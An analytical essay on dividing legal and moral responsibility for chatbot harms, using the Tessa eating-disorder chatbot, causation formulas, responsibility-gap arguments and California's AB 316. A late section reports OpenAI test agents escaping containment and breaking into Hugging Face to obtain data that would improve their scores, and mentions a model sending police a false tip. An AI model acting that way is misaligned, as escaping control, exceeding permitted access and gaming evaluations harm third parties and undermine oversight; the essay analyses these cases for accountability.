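Under the usual legal test for causation, the but-for test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without that act. If Rauws's account is right, Cass's upgrade was a but-for cause of the calorie advice.

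The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose a user reads two harmful replies on the same evening, one from the researchers' script and one from the vendor's generative model, and either would have made her relapse. She would still have relapsed if she had read only one of them, so the test implies that neither caused her relapse. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) describes a rescue in which three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. The rescue did not depend on any one walker, so the test implies that none of them caused it.

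The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a better test, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually occurred, were together enough for the harm, and would not have been enough without the act. The harmful script and the user's vulnerability form one such set, and the generated answer and her vulnerability form another, so both replies were causes. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) called Wright's theory the most successful and influential recent work on the subject.

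The test still needs a definition of "enough", as Halpern (2014) points out in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. In his example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoned tea and a person who drinks it seem enough for a death, so the test appears to make Claire a cause. Wright answers that the poison counts only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition does not make the set of conditions any more sufficient, since she dies either way. He prefers to start with a model that lists the relevant events and how each depends on the others. For the user with two harmful replies, the model would have to include when she read each one, because a reply that arrived after her relapse did not cause it.

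### How decisive was each act?

Both tests give only a yes-or-no result. Braham and van Hees accept that being a cause does not come in degrees, but they think one act can still contribute more than another. Philosophers dispute this, and *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) takes up the question.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an act came to being decisive. They count *k*, the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this act. The degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), or 0 if the act was not a cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any supporter could have changed the result by switching their vote, so *k* is 0 and each supporter has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before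 one vote mattered, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6.

These numbers need not add up to 1, so they cannot be used to divide a bill. Shares based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to share the gains from cooperation, do add up to 1. Applying it to harm means considering every order in which the parties' failures could occur one at a time. In each order, one failure turns a safe situation into a harmful one. A party's share is the fraction of orders in which its failure does so.

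In a simplified version of the Tessa case, harm requires three failures: the vendor adds generated answers, the nonprofit does not test them, and the researchers keep no right of review. Any one party could have prevented the harm by acting differently, so each has a *k* of 0 and a responsibility of 1. The failures can occur in six orders, and the last one always completes the harm. Each party's failure comes last in two of the six, so its Shapley value is 1/3.

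The nonprofit could not excuse itself by saying it was only a third of the problem, because testing would have prevented all of the harm. But if the three parties were equally careless and had to share a $900,000 bill, it would be sensible for each to pay $300,000.

In the case of the user who read two harmful replies, the vendor's answer becomes decisive only if the bad script is removed, so *k* is 1 and the vendor's responsibility is 1/2. The researchers' responsibility is 1/2 for the same reason. Each party's Shapley value is also 1/2, because whichever reply comes first causes the harm, and each comes first in one of the two possible orders.

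If ten companies had each supplied a reply that was harmful enough by itself to cause the injury, both measures would give each company only 1/10. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, often rejects this reduction, because one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink when another also caused the injury. The law seems right for the user, since a bad script does not make a generated answer any safer. The smaller shares make more sense for dividing the cost among the defendants.

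The Shapley value and Chockler and Halpern's formula can also disagree about the same facts. Suppose the vendor's generated answer would have harmed the user by itself. The researchers' script would also have harmed her without that answer, but only because the nonprofit let her take a course meant for people at risk when she was already ill. The vendor's answer makes the difference in four of the six orders in which the three contributions can be added, so its Shapley value is 2/3, and the others get 1/6 each. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives all three 1/2.

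Braham and van Hees's method gives a third answer. They list every combination of the actual acts that would have been enough to cause the harm, then count the combinations in which each act is necessary. The vendor's answer is necessary in three: alone, with the script, and with the nonprofit's mistake. The script and the nonprofit's mistake are each necessary in only one, the combination of those two without the vendor's answer. The counts total five, so the vendor's share is 3/5 and the others get 1/5 each.

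| Situation | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Braham and van Hees's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needs all three failures | 1 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Either of two bad replies is enough | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| The vendor's answer is enough, and so are the script and the nonprofit's mistake together | 1/2 each | Vendor 2/3, others 1/6 each | Vendor 3/5, others 1/5 each |

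The vendor in the last row would owe $600,000 of a $900,000 bill by the Shapley value and $540,000 by Braham and van Hees's method. Braham and van Hees object that Shapley's original argument for his formula assumes that when two separate games are combined, the new shares follow from the old. They see no reason to assume this for causal situations, because combining two of them can create an entirely new one.

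Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, defend the Shapley value without that assumption. They require that the shares add up to the whole group's blame, that the parties' names make no difference, and that a party's share does not fall if the amount it adds to the blame of each possible group stays the same or rises. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. Friedenberg and Halpern also cite Ferey and Dehez, who found that when the damage each wrongdoer did depended on what others had done before, the Shapley value gave reasonable results, in line with some earlier case law.

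The first condition is open to question. Friedenberg and Halpern note that the philosopher D. E. Cooper compared some group wrongs to a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it. A court that divides damages has to make the shares add up, but moral blame may not divide that way.

All these examples treat the harm as certain once the failures occur, but a generative model gives a bad answer only some of the time. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allocates responsibility among several parties when chance affects the outcome.

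### What each party believed

Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately from responsibility. A party's degree of blame is the responsibility it should have expected to bear, given its beliefs before it acted. This is the average of its responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by the probability it gave each one. Suppose ten marksmen in a firing squad shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

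Suppose a nonprofit skips testing because it sees only a 10% chance that testing would make a difference. Its blame is (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0), or 0.1.

Under this formula, an organization can reduce its blame by staying ignorant. A second nonprofit that never opens its complaints might put the chance at 1%, and its blame would be 0.01. A third might read a complaint like the one NEDA received in October 2022, put the chance at 60%, and still do nothing. Its blame would be 0.6. All three failed to run the same test, but the one that never opened its complaints gets the least blame. Beliefs are also hard to prove, and Halpern notes that companies often delete emails to hide what they knew.

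Chockler and Halpern propose calculating blame from the beliefs that a party should have had. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The patient has high blood pressure and dies. Given the doctor's actual beliefs, his blame is 0. But the medical literature documents the danger, so he should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. Given the beliefs he would then have had, his blame is high.

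If a reasonable nonprofit would have put the chance at 60%, this correction gives all three nonprofits a blame of 0.6. Ignorance no longer lowers a nonprofit's blame, but knowingly ignoring a serious danger now counts the same as carelessly failing to notice it, though the first is worse. Halpern suggests that actual beliefs matter when a court considers intent, and that the beliefs a party should have had may be more appropriate for liability. A fair account of a nonprofit's conduct would therefore need blame calculated both ways.

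The snack complaint should have made NEDA less confident in Tessa's replies, but the formula cannot determine whether that confidence should then have been 20% or 60%. A court would have to decide that without hindsight, much as it decides whether someone was negligent.

Philosophers also struggle to explain why anyone deserves blame for what they did not know. Greenberg's *What Does It Say About Me* gives the example of a doctor who never asks her patient about allergies and prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. Some philosophers think people deserve blame only for what they choose to do. According to the thesis *Involuntary Consent*, they usually respond to such cases by tracing the ignorance back to an earlier wrong choice.

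For NEDA, that choice might be the decision not to ask the researchers who had written the snack advice. This works if somebody at NEDA thought of asking and decided not to. If nobody did, the failure to ask also resulted from ignorance, and the search has to go further back, perhaps to the decision to offer Tessa without putting anyone in charge of complaints. Negligence law doesn't require this search, because its test is what a reasonable organisation would have done.

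Even when everyone's beliefs are correct, nobody may seem to blame for a harm they cause together. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to do so, concludes that his own restraint would achieve nothing, and overfishes, so the fish die out. If blame depends on how far each fisherman thought he could change the outcome, each has almost none. Nor were his beliefs wrong, because he predicted correctly what the others would do. The organisations behind a chatbot could make the same excuse if each correctly expected the others to ignore any proposal for a joint safety check.

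Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the group, asking how far its members could have reduced the chance of harm by coordinating, and at what cost. The group's blame is the reduction in probability multiplied by (*N* − extra cost)/*N*, so the larger *N* is, the less the cost reduces the blame. Suppose that, for an extra $5,000, the vendor could have announced each update and the nonprofit could have tested it, cutting the chance of a serious injury from 30% to 5%. If *N* is $100,000, the group's blame is 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24. If the reduction required both organisations but not the researchers, the Shapley value gives the vendor and the nonprofit about 0.12 each and the researchers nothing.

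Cost also affects how much blame each member gets. In one of their examples, a seven-member committee wrongly rejects a bill. A member who could have changed her vote at a cost of 500 gets a blame of 0.120, while a member with the same beliefs but a cost of 2,000 gets 0.073. By this measure, the low cost of testing Tessa increases NEDA's blame.

### Responsibility without shares

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees set out conditions for responsibility that do not require calculating a share. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if their act was a cause of it under the NESS test and they had a reasonable alternative with a higher "avoidance potential". An act's avoidance potential is the number of situations, given what the others might feasibly do, in which a person who chose that act would not be a cause of the outcome.

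A party can be responsible for a harm even if the alternative open to it would not have prevented that harm. If two snipers shoot the same victim, and either shot would have killed him, each is responsible because each could have avoided being a cause of the death. By the same reasoning, the vendor in the example of the two harmful replies could not excuse itself by saying that the script would have made the user relapse anyway. But the alternative must be reasonable. A driver who hands over his car to an armed robber is not responsible for the robbery that follows, because nobody could fairly expect him to risk his life.

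When harm occurs only if all three parties fail, the vendor, the nonprofit and the researchers can all be responsible for it. The vendor could have left the feature off, the nonprofit could have tested it, and the researchers could have asked for a right of review. Treating each as responsible fits the moral position better than giving each a third of the blame, because one party's failure does not make another's less serious. However, the theory assumes that everyone knows what each combination of acts will lead to. If NEDA did not know about the upgrade, a court or critic would still have to decide what it should have known.

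### What the formulas leave out

None of these causal shares measures how wrong an act was. Braham and van Hees describe a junior officer who orders soldiers to execute a prisoner while a senior officer, whom they would have obeyed, says nothing. The order and the silence have equal causal shares, but the senior officer is clearly more responsible because he had the authority to stop the execution. Similarly, a vendor that deliberately hid an upgrade and a nonprofit that forgot to run a test could each have a causal share of 1/2.

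Chockler and Halpern admit that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a party had, and that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) warns that the Shapley value can assign more blame to whoever contributed most to a joint task, and describes a broader framework with nine factors, including role, knowledge and intent. Including more factors is closer to how people think about blame, but someone must still decide how much each one counts.

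The size of an act can sometimes stand in for its seriousness. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. They give each person a responsibility of 1/2, but removing either load would have prevented the collapse, so their own definition gives each person 1. Braham and van Hees's method can treat each pound as a separate act, which divides the causal contribution 90% to 10%. That seems fair for rubbish, but carelessness has no comparable unit of measurement.

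The results also depend on which acts the model includes. If the vendor would have ignored the researchers' right of review, as Cass might have done if it told nobody about the upgrade, the researchers' failure to secure that right made no difference. The Shapley values then change from 1/3 each to 1/2 for the vendor, 1/2 for the nonprofit and 0 for the researchers. If instead the right would have worked, but the model counts switching on the feature and failing to announce it as two separate acts by the vendor, both necessary for the harm, Braham and van Hees's method gives the vendor 1/2 and the others 1/4 each.

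Halpern sees this dependence as an advantage because it makes people argue about which model best describes the world. When a drunk 18-year-old dies on a sharp bend, a road engineer may reasonably focus on the bend and a politician on the drinking age. Considering both helps prevent the next accident. In a lawsuit, though, each defendant would hire an expert to propose the model that gave it the smallest share, and there may be no correct way to choose between counting one act or two. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests a more modest use for such numbers: ranking causes by relevance, even if the exact values mean little.

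People seem to reason somewhat like this. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado that used a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility to group members better than a simple counterfactual test or a measure of how far off each player's count was. Halpern adds that later research found people also consider how many ways an act could have become decisive. The measure might therefore help lawyers predict a jury's percentages, but it would not show that those percentages were fair.

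The calculations are most useful for testing excuses. They show that a party can be fully decisive even when many others contributed, and that an act can be a cause even if the harm would have happened anyway. They are much less useful for setting exact shares. If all three failures were necessary, jurors might start with a third each and then assign the vendor more because it hid the upgrade, but they would have no formula for how much more.

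## Can the parties blame the system's own unpredictable behaviour?

Chockler and Halpern's formula ties blame to what a party should have expected, so a party might also offer the system's unpredictability as an excuse. If Rauws's account is right, nobody at Cass wrote Tessa's calorie advice, and nobody could have predicted which sentences the generative model would produce. Cass could argue that the model acted on its own. Air Canada argued this more bluntly when it treated its chatbot as a separate legal entity, and lost. Some philosophers have argued more carefully that when a machine is unpredictable enough, nobody is to blame for what it does.

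### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had some control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning system works out its own way of doing a task, so its makers and operators cannot fully control or foresee what it does.
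3. If it causes harm in a way they could not control or foresee, they do not deserve blame for that harm.
4. The system does not deserve blame either, because it is not a moral agent.
5. So nobody deserves blame.

Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while people use them. Society could give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

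Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose a weapon that selects its own targets kills surrendering soldiers. The programmers may have warned the army that it could choose wrongly, and the officer who sent it out did not pick the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for such deaths, so he concludes that armies should not use these weapons. A vendor that borrowed this argument would be giving a reason why it should never have released its system.

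### Choosing to release an unpredictable system

The premise about control and foresight is partly true of chatbots. A generative model usually stays the same between updates, so it does not drift out of its makers' control as Matthias's learning machines might. But nobody can check its answers to every possible prompt. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, estimates that OpenAI's now-retired GPT-4 could take about 10^640,000 different full-length prompts.

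The usual reply is that the parties control whether to release such a system. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still to blame for choosing to drink and drive. Cass likewise controlled whether Tessa produced new sentences at all, even though it could not control each one.

Hilbert extends this reply to the whole process of building an AI system. People choose what the system should optimise, select its training data, and decide who will use it and with what safeguards. Users then write the prompts, and somebody is responsible for monitoring the results. Hilbert concludes that every output traces back to human choices, though unforeseeable behaviour can reduce each person's responsibility.

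Tracing an output to a choice shows only that the choice was a cause. Whoever chose the training data for a general-purpose model may have had no idea that a charity would use the model. Hilbert's account is more useful for identifying the choice that created the danger. In Tessa's case, this was the decision to offer generated answers to people at risk of an eating disorder.

Blame for taking a risk also differs from blame for the harm that follows. Suppose a hospital's clinicians test a chatbot in 50,000 conversations and find no harmful replies. The true rate could still be as high as 0.006% (3 ÷ 50,000), or 60 harmful conversations in a million. If the chatbot helps many more patients than that, releasing it may be reasonable, and the hospital may deserve no blame when one patient gets hurt. This is probably the strongest example of a responsibility gap. It resembles a rare side effect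 of a good medicine, where the injured patient may still deserve compensation and an explanation.

### More than one kind of gap

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of gap in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A culpability gap arises when nobody deserves blame or punishment. A moral accountability gap arises when the people involved cannot understand the system's behaviour or explain it to those it affects. A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from the institutions that use the system. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who ought to prevent harm do not recognise that duty or cannot carry it out.

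No single measure closes all four gaps. Paying compensation does not explain why the harm happened, and an explainable model helps little if nobody is assigned to monitor it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing the whole arrangement, including the organisation around the software, so that the system responds to relevant human reasons and at least one person understands both its abilities and their own responsibility for it.

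For Tessa, clear assignments and a published investigation would have helped more than a better theory of blame.

Other philosophers think the worry is exaggerated. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies. People can demand answers, impose penalties and change how they treat a system without first finding one culprit who meets every condition for blame. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would be bad.

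Königs's challenge is hard to answer in the hospital's case. If the hospital was careful, the law compensates the patient, and designers still have reasons to improve the chatbot, it is unclear what is missing apart from someone to be angry with. A responsibility gap would matter more if companies could create one deliberately by choosing systems they do not understand and then pleading ignorance. That possibility is a good reason for the law to restrict the excuse.

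### California's ban on the autonomy defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved that October, restricts this defence. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". In a Californian claim over Tessa, this would cover Cass, any upstream developer, and probably NEDA, since offering a chatbot to the public seems to count as using it.

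Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI to include a system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. The upgraded Tessa clearly meets this definition. The scripted version is a borderline case because it only chose among prewritten replies. The researchers would have little use for the defence the law forbids, because they would argue that Cass changed the system, and the law permits that argument.

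AB 316 does not make anyone liable. An injured user must still prove negligence or a defect, and the defendant keeps every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A chatbot is presumably neither, so Cass could ask a jury to assign part of the fault to NEDA but not to Tessa. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on other defences, according to a floor analysis by the California Legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded opposition from TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce, and support from the state's federation of labour unions.

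The exception for foreseeability could let much of the old defence back in, because a company that may not argue that the AI acted by itself can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives a good answer. In negligence law, a defendant generally needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, and if people know that they sometimes exceed their instructions, then that unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk.

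One case they cite is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), from the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Workmen left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps, and a boy knocked one into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play, so the court held the defendant liable. Similarly, Cass could not have predicted that Tessa would recommend a 1,000-calorie deficit to Maxwell in May 2023, but it could have predicted that a model asked about healthy eating might offer ordinary weight-loss advice.

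The answer depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. Almost any injury is foreseeable if the court calls it "harm to a user", but almost none is if the court includes the exact words on the screen. For Tessa, "advice to diet, given to someone at risk of an eating disorder" seems about right, because a careful vendor could have tested for it.

### Unexpected behaviour in European law

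The European Union's product liability directive addresses unpredictability more directly. Recital 32, in its preamble, states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The claimant still has to prove a defect, with help from the directive's presumptions, but the vendor cannot defend itself merely by showing that it did not expect the behaviour.

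Article 11(1)(e) seems to support the opposite answer. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product reached the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. The test concerns the most advanced knowledge available, so a vendor cannot use the defence merely because it knew less than its competitors. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice read the similar defence in the 1985 directive this way, but added that the knowledge must have been accessible.

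The two provisions are consistent if the defect is a tendency rather than a particular answer. A vendor may be unable to predict what its chatbot will say to a particular user, but could still discover that it sometimes recommends dieting. Maxwell discovered this by asking Tessa ordinary questions, so the defence would almost certainly fail for the calorie advice.

Blaming the system's unpredictability could succeed as a defence when no existing test would reveal the danger. Suppose a chatbot became harmful only after months of conversation with the same person, and researchers had no way to detect this when the vendor released it. The vendor might have a defence for the earliest injuries. If it still controlled the software's updates, it would lose that defence for injuries that occurred after someone published a way to find the problem.

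Member states may deny manufacturers this defence. They can keep existing laws that do so, or adopt new ones for particular categories of product if the public interest justifies it. Two users with the same injury could therefore get different results in different countries.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An attack in July 2026 tests the autonomy defence better than Tessa does, because the developer was also running the system. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of experimental AI agents when hundreds of them escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were apparently looking for data that would improve their scores. Hugging Face said they accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

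California sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* disputes the gap argument's premises about both control and foresight. On control, the state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing, used an environment with known kinds of weakness, and supervised it poorly. On foresight, it alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew its models behaved unpredictably, and missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Attorney General Rob Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines", as Wells (2026) reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

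These are allegations, and some of the evidence may be weaker than it seems. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. By Xinhua's account of the complaint, it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The total is relevant to the claim that OpenAI misled the public. But it helps to prove that the July attack was foreseeable only if OpenAI knew, or should have known, about enough of the incidents beforehand. Some of the similar attacks were identified only afterwards. The alleged warning signs in the weeks before the break-in are stronger evidence that the attack was foreseeable.

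OpenAI's public response does not rely on the agents' autonomy. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told the Associated Press the suit "appears to single out" the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that OpenAI says it notified the affected organisations.

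The claim that the problem is wider than OpenAI has some support. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several nonprofits filed against five AI developers, cites reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police. But if every major lab had identified the danger before July, OpenAI could hardly call it unforeseeable. OpenAI did describe the attack as an "unprecedented cyber incident", but people can expect a kind of accident before it first happens.

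AB 316 is more relevant to another suit, filed on 29 September by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit. LASST relies on the statute to argue that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". LASST says the attack forced it to divert staff and money, but it will have to show that this gives it the right to sue, since the agents broke into someone else's servers and Hugging Face is not a party to the suit.

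Neither suit is likely to show how a court would divide liability for damages. LASST wants an order against unauthorised access, not money. The state wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The European directive would not have helped Hugging Face even if the attack had happened in Europe after December 2026. It provides compensation for natural persons, not companies, and OpenAI had not put the experimental agents on the market.

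Others might still share responsibility in a claim for damages. California is suing both OpenAI Group, the company, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The foundation's share should depend on what its directors knew about the tests and what they could have stopped. OpenAI could use the exception in AB 316 to argue that Hugging Face, or the makers of software the agents exploited, had neglected basic security. That argument would be weak against a company whose only failing was a flaw nobody had discovered. Individual managers may also deserve blame, particularly anyone who approved testing without safeguards after seeing signs of an escape.

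The agents worked out how to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI gave them the goal of doing well on a hacking test and chose the environment they worked in. If the state proves its main allegations, very little of the case would fall into a responsibility gap.

### Do people blame the machine?

AB 316 stops a defendant from making the autonomy argument in court, but jurors may still think that way. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart gave 347 participants a story in which an AI system risked poisoning people by using a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. Participants were willing to blame the system, especially when they thought it understood the risk. The more sophisticated it was, the more they seemed to shift blame from its user to the system.

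In *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine*, Minjoo Joo (2024) found across three studies that people blamed an AI system more when they saw it as having a humanlike mind. Seeing the system this way reduced the blame they gave the company when they had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately.

Other experiments suggest that consumers can react more negatively to a system's owner when the system is humanlike. In *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi report eight studies of harmful mistakes by brands. Consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm made the mistake than when a person did, but this difference shrank when the algorithm had human characteristics or used machine learning. The studies measured attitudes to brands rather than shares of blame, which may explain part of the conflict with Joo's results.

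Companies may also benefit from automation when the machine seems to have no mind. In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) found that when an algorithm discriminated rather than a person, people felt less outrage, attributed less prejudice to it, and were less inclined to hold the company responsible. Depending on the harm, a vendor might therefore gain sympathy by making its chatbot seem either independent or like a mere tool.

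All these participants judged short stories, whereas jurors hear weeks of evidence and receive instructions from a judge. Joo's results still suggest that, as a precaution, a verdict form that asks jurors to divide 100% of the fault should list only people and organisations, and that the judge should tell jurors not to reserve any for the machine.

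## Should it count in anyone's favour that the system was simple?

In the autonomy defence, the blame falls on a system for doing more than its makers could predict. After Maxwell published her account, NEDA argued almost the opposite, that Tessa was too simple to behave as she described. In Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023), Liz Thompson called Tessa an "algorithmic program" as opposed to "a highly functional AI system", and said it was "a closed system". Thompson said Tessa gave set replies to set inputs and told users when it had not understood them. Fitzsimmons-Craft made a similar point about the original design, saying that Tessa "couldn't go off the rails".

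A low-capability claim is the claim that a system was too simple or limited for the people behind it to bear full responsibility. Such a claim can mean at least five things, and evidence for one may not support another.

| The claim | What it would have to show |
|---|---|
| "It was not AI" | The version in use fell outside the legal definition of AI, and the rule at issue applies only to AI |
| "It could not have caused this" | The version in use could not produce the harmful words, or the words could not have hurt this user |
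| "We told users not to rely on it" | Users saw a warning about this danger and could act on it, and no reasonable redesign would have removed the danger |
| "We could not foresee the harm" | A careful organisation that knew the system and its users would not have expected this kind of harm |
| "We never meant it to replace people" | The organisation did not offer it as a replacement and had no reason to expect people to use it as one |

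### Was Tessa AI?

NEDA did not describe Tessa consistently. In March 2023, according to Michigan Public, Thompson used the phrase "AI-assisted technology" in an email telling helpline volunteers about the move to Tessa. Once the calorie advice became public, she played down the AI. She could have been sincere both times, because even the scripted Tessa used an algorithm to classify messages. But because NEDA's descriptions changed with the occasion, they are poor evidence of what the software was.

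A court could instead apply the definition in the EU's AI Act, under which an AI system works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as content or recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat inference as essential. They exclude programs that only follow fixed rules written by people, such as an ordinary spreadsheet or a chess program that scores positions by such rules. A spam filter that learned from emails people had labelled does count as AI, as do early expert systems that drew medical conclusions from specialists' encoded knowledge.

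Judging by these examples, Tessa's script alone would probably not be AI. The status of the classifying algorithm is less clear. If X2AI trained it on labelled messages, it closely resembled the spam filter, but if it only looked for listed keywords, it was more like the spreadsheet. Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* (2023) cites a 2019 paper that described Tess, the company's main chatbot, as AI based on machine learning and "emotion algorithms". The original Tessa may therefore have counted as AI too, if it used the same technology. The upgraded version clearly did, because it composed its own text.

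Sarah Chase, NEDA's head of communications, told Gizmodo that Tessa "isn't learning as it goes". That would not exclude Tessa from the definition, because the European Commission treats learning after release as optional. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans to update them as new cases arise, so the status of a borderline chatbot could change.

Some legal duties depend on whether a system is classified as AI. The AI Act's rule that people must know they are talking to a machine applies only to AI systems, and Utah's law on mental-health chatbots covers only those that use generative AI. The classification matters much less to someone seeking compensation. The European Union's product liability directive covers all software, and one of its aims is to give claimants "the same level of protection irrespective of the technology involved". Under it, a spreadsheet that miscalculated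 drug doses could be as defective as a language model that recommended the wrong doses.

Simplicity can still affect how hard a claim is to prove. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of the technical complexity that can ease a claimant's burden of proof. Someone suing over a scripted chatbot would probably not get this help, but she would need it less, because a court could order the vendor to disclose the relevant script.

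The snack advice of October 2022 shows that "it was not AI" may be a weak defence. If Rauws is right that the advice was prewritten, Tessa encouraged dieting without using a generative model. Ostroff, who reported the advice, told Michigan Public, "It doesn't matter if it's rule-based [AI] or generative, it's all fat-phobic."

Rauws's explanation may help Cass against a product claim, but it does not reduce Cass's blame. Unlike a generated answer, a prewritten line has wording that somebody chose, and somebody put this one into a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders. Cass ran the platform, so it was in the best position to find out who did.

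### "Couldn't go off the rails"

The claim that a system could not have caused the harm can be a complete defence. If the version a user talked to could not produce certain words, those words must have come from somewhere else. Fitzsimmons-Craft's remark provides this defence for the calorie advice. It does not prove that the scripted replies were always harmless, and her team's own transcripts contained some harmful ones.

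NEDA's version of the claim was out of date. Before the withdrawal, Chase told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script", although by Rauws's account Cass had removed that limit in 2022. NEDA may well have believed what it said, but the belief was dangerous because a report that a chatbot has written a calorie target looks like a fabrication to anyone who thinks it can't write one. Chase publicly accused Maxwell of lying. The same belief may help explain why NEDA did not investigate further after Ostroff's complaint.

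Another problem with calling a system simple is that it can be limited at most tasks and still be capable enough at one to hurt somebody. When Gizmodo's reporters typed "I hate my body" and "I want to be thin so badly", Tessa failed to respond to either. Yet it gave Maxwell weight-loss advice and told her to measure her body composition with calipers, reportedly after she had said she had an eating disorder. Tessa gave diet tips fluently, and they were more dangerous because it was bad at recognising distress.

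### Telling users not to rely on it

Rauws said that Tessa's generated answers carried disclaimers. Thompson told Gizmodo that Tessa was not meant to replace in-person mental health care, and that people in crisis should text a crisis line. The effect of such notices depends on their wording. A user could read a general statement that a chatbot does not give medical advice and still not know that the calorie target on her screen was dangerous for her in particular. Such a statement would also fit poorly with a charity's invitation to learn from the chatbot over eight sessions.

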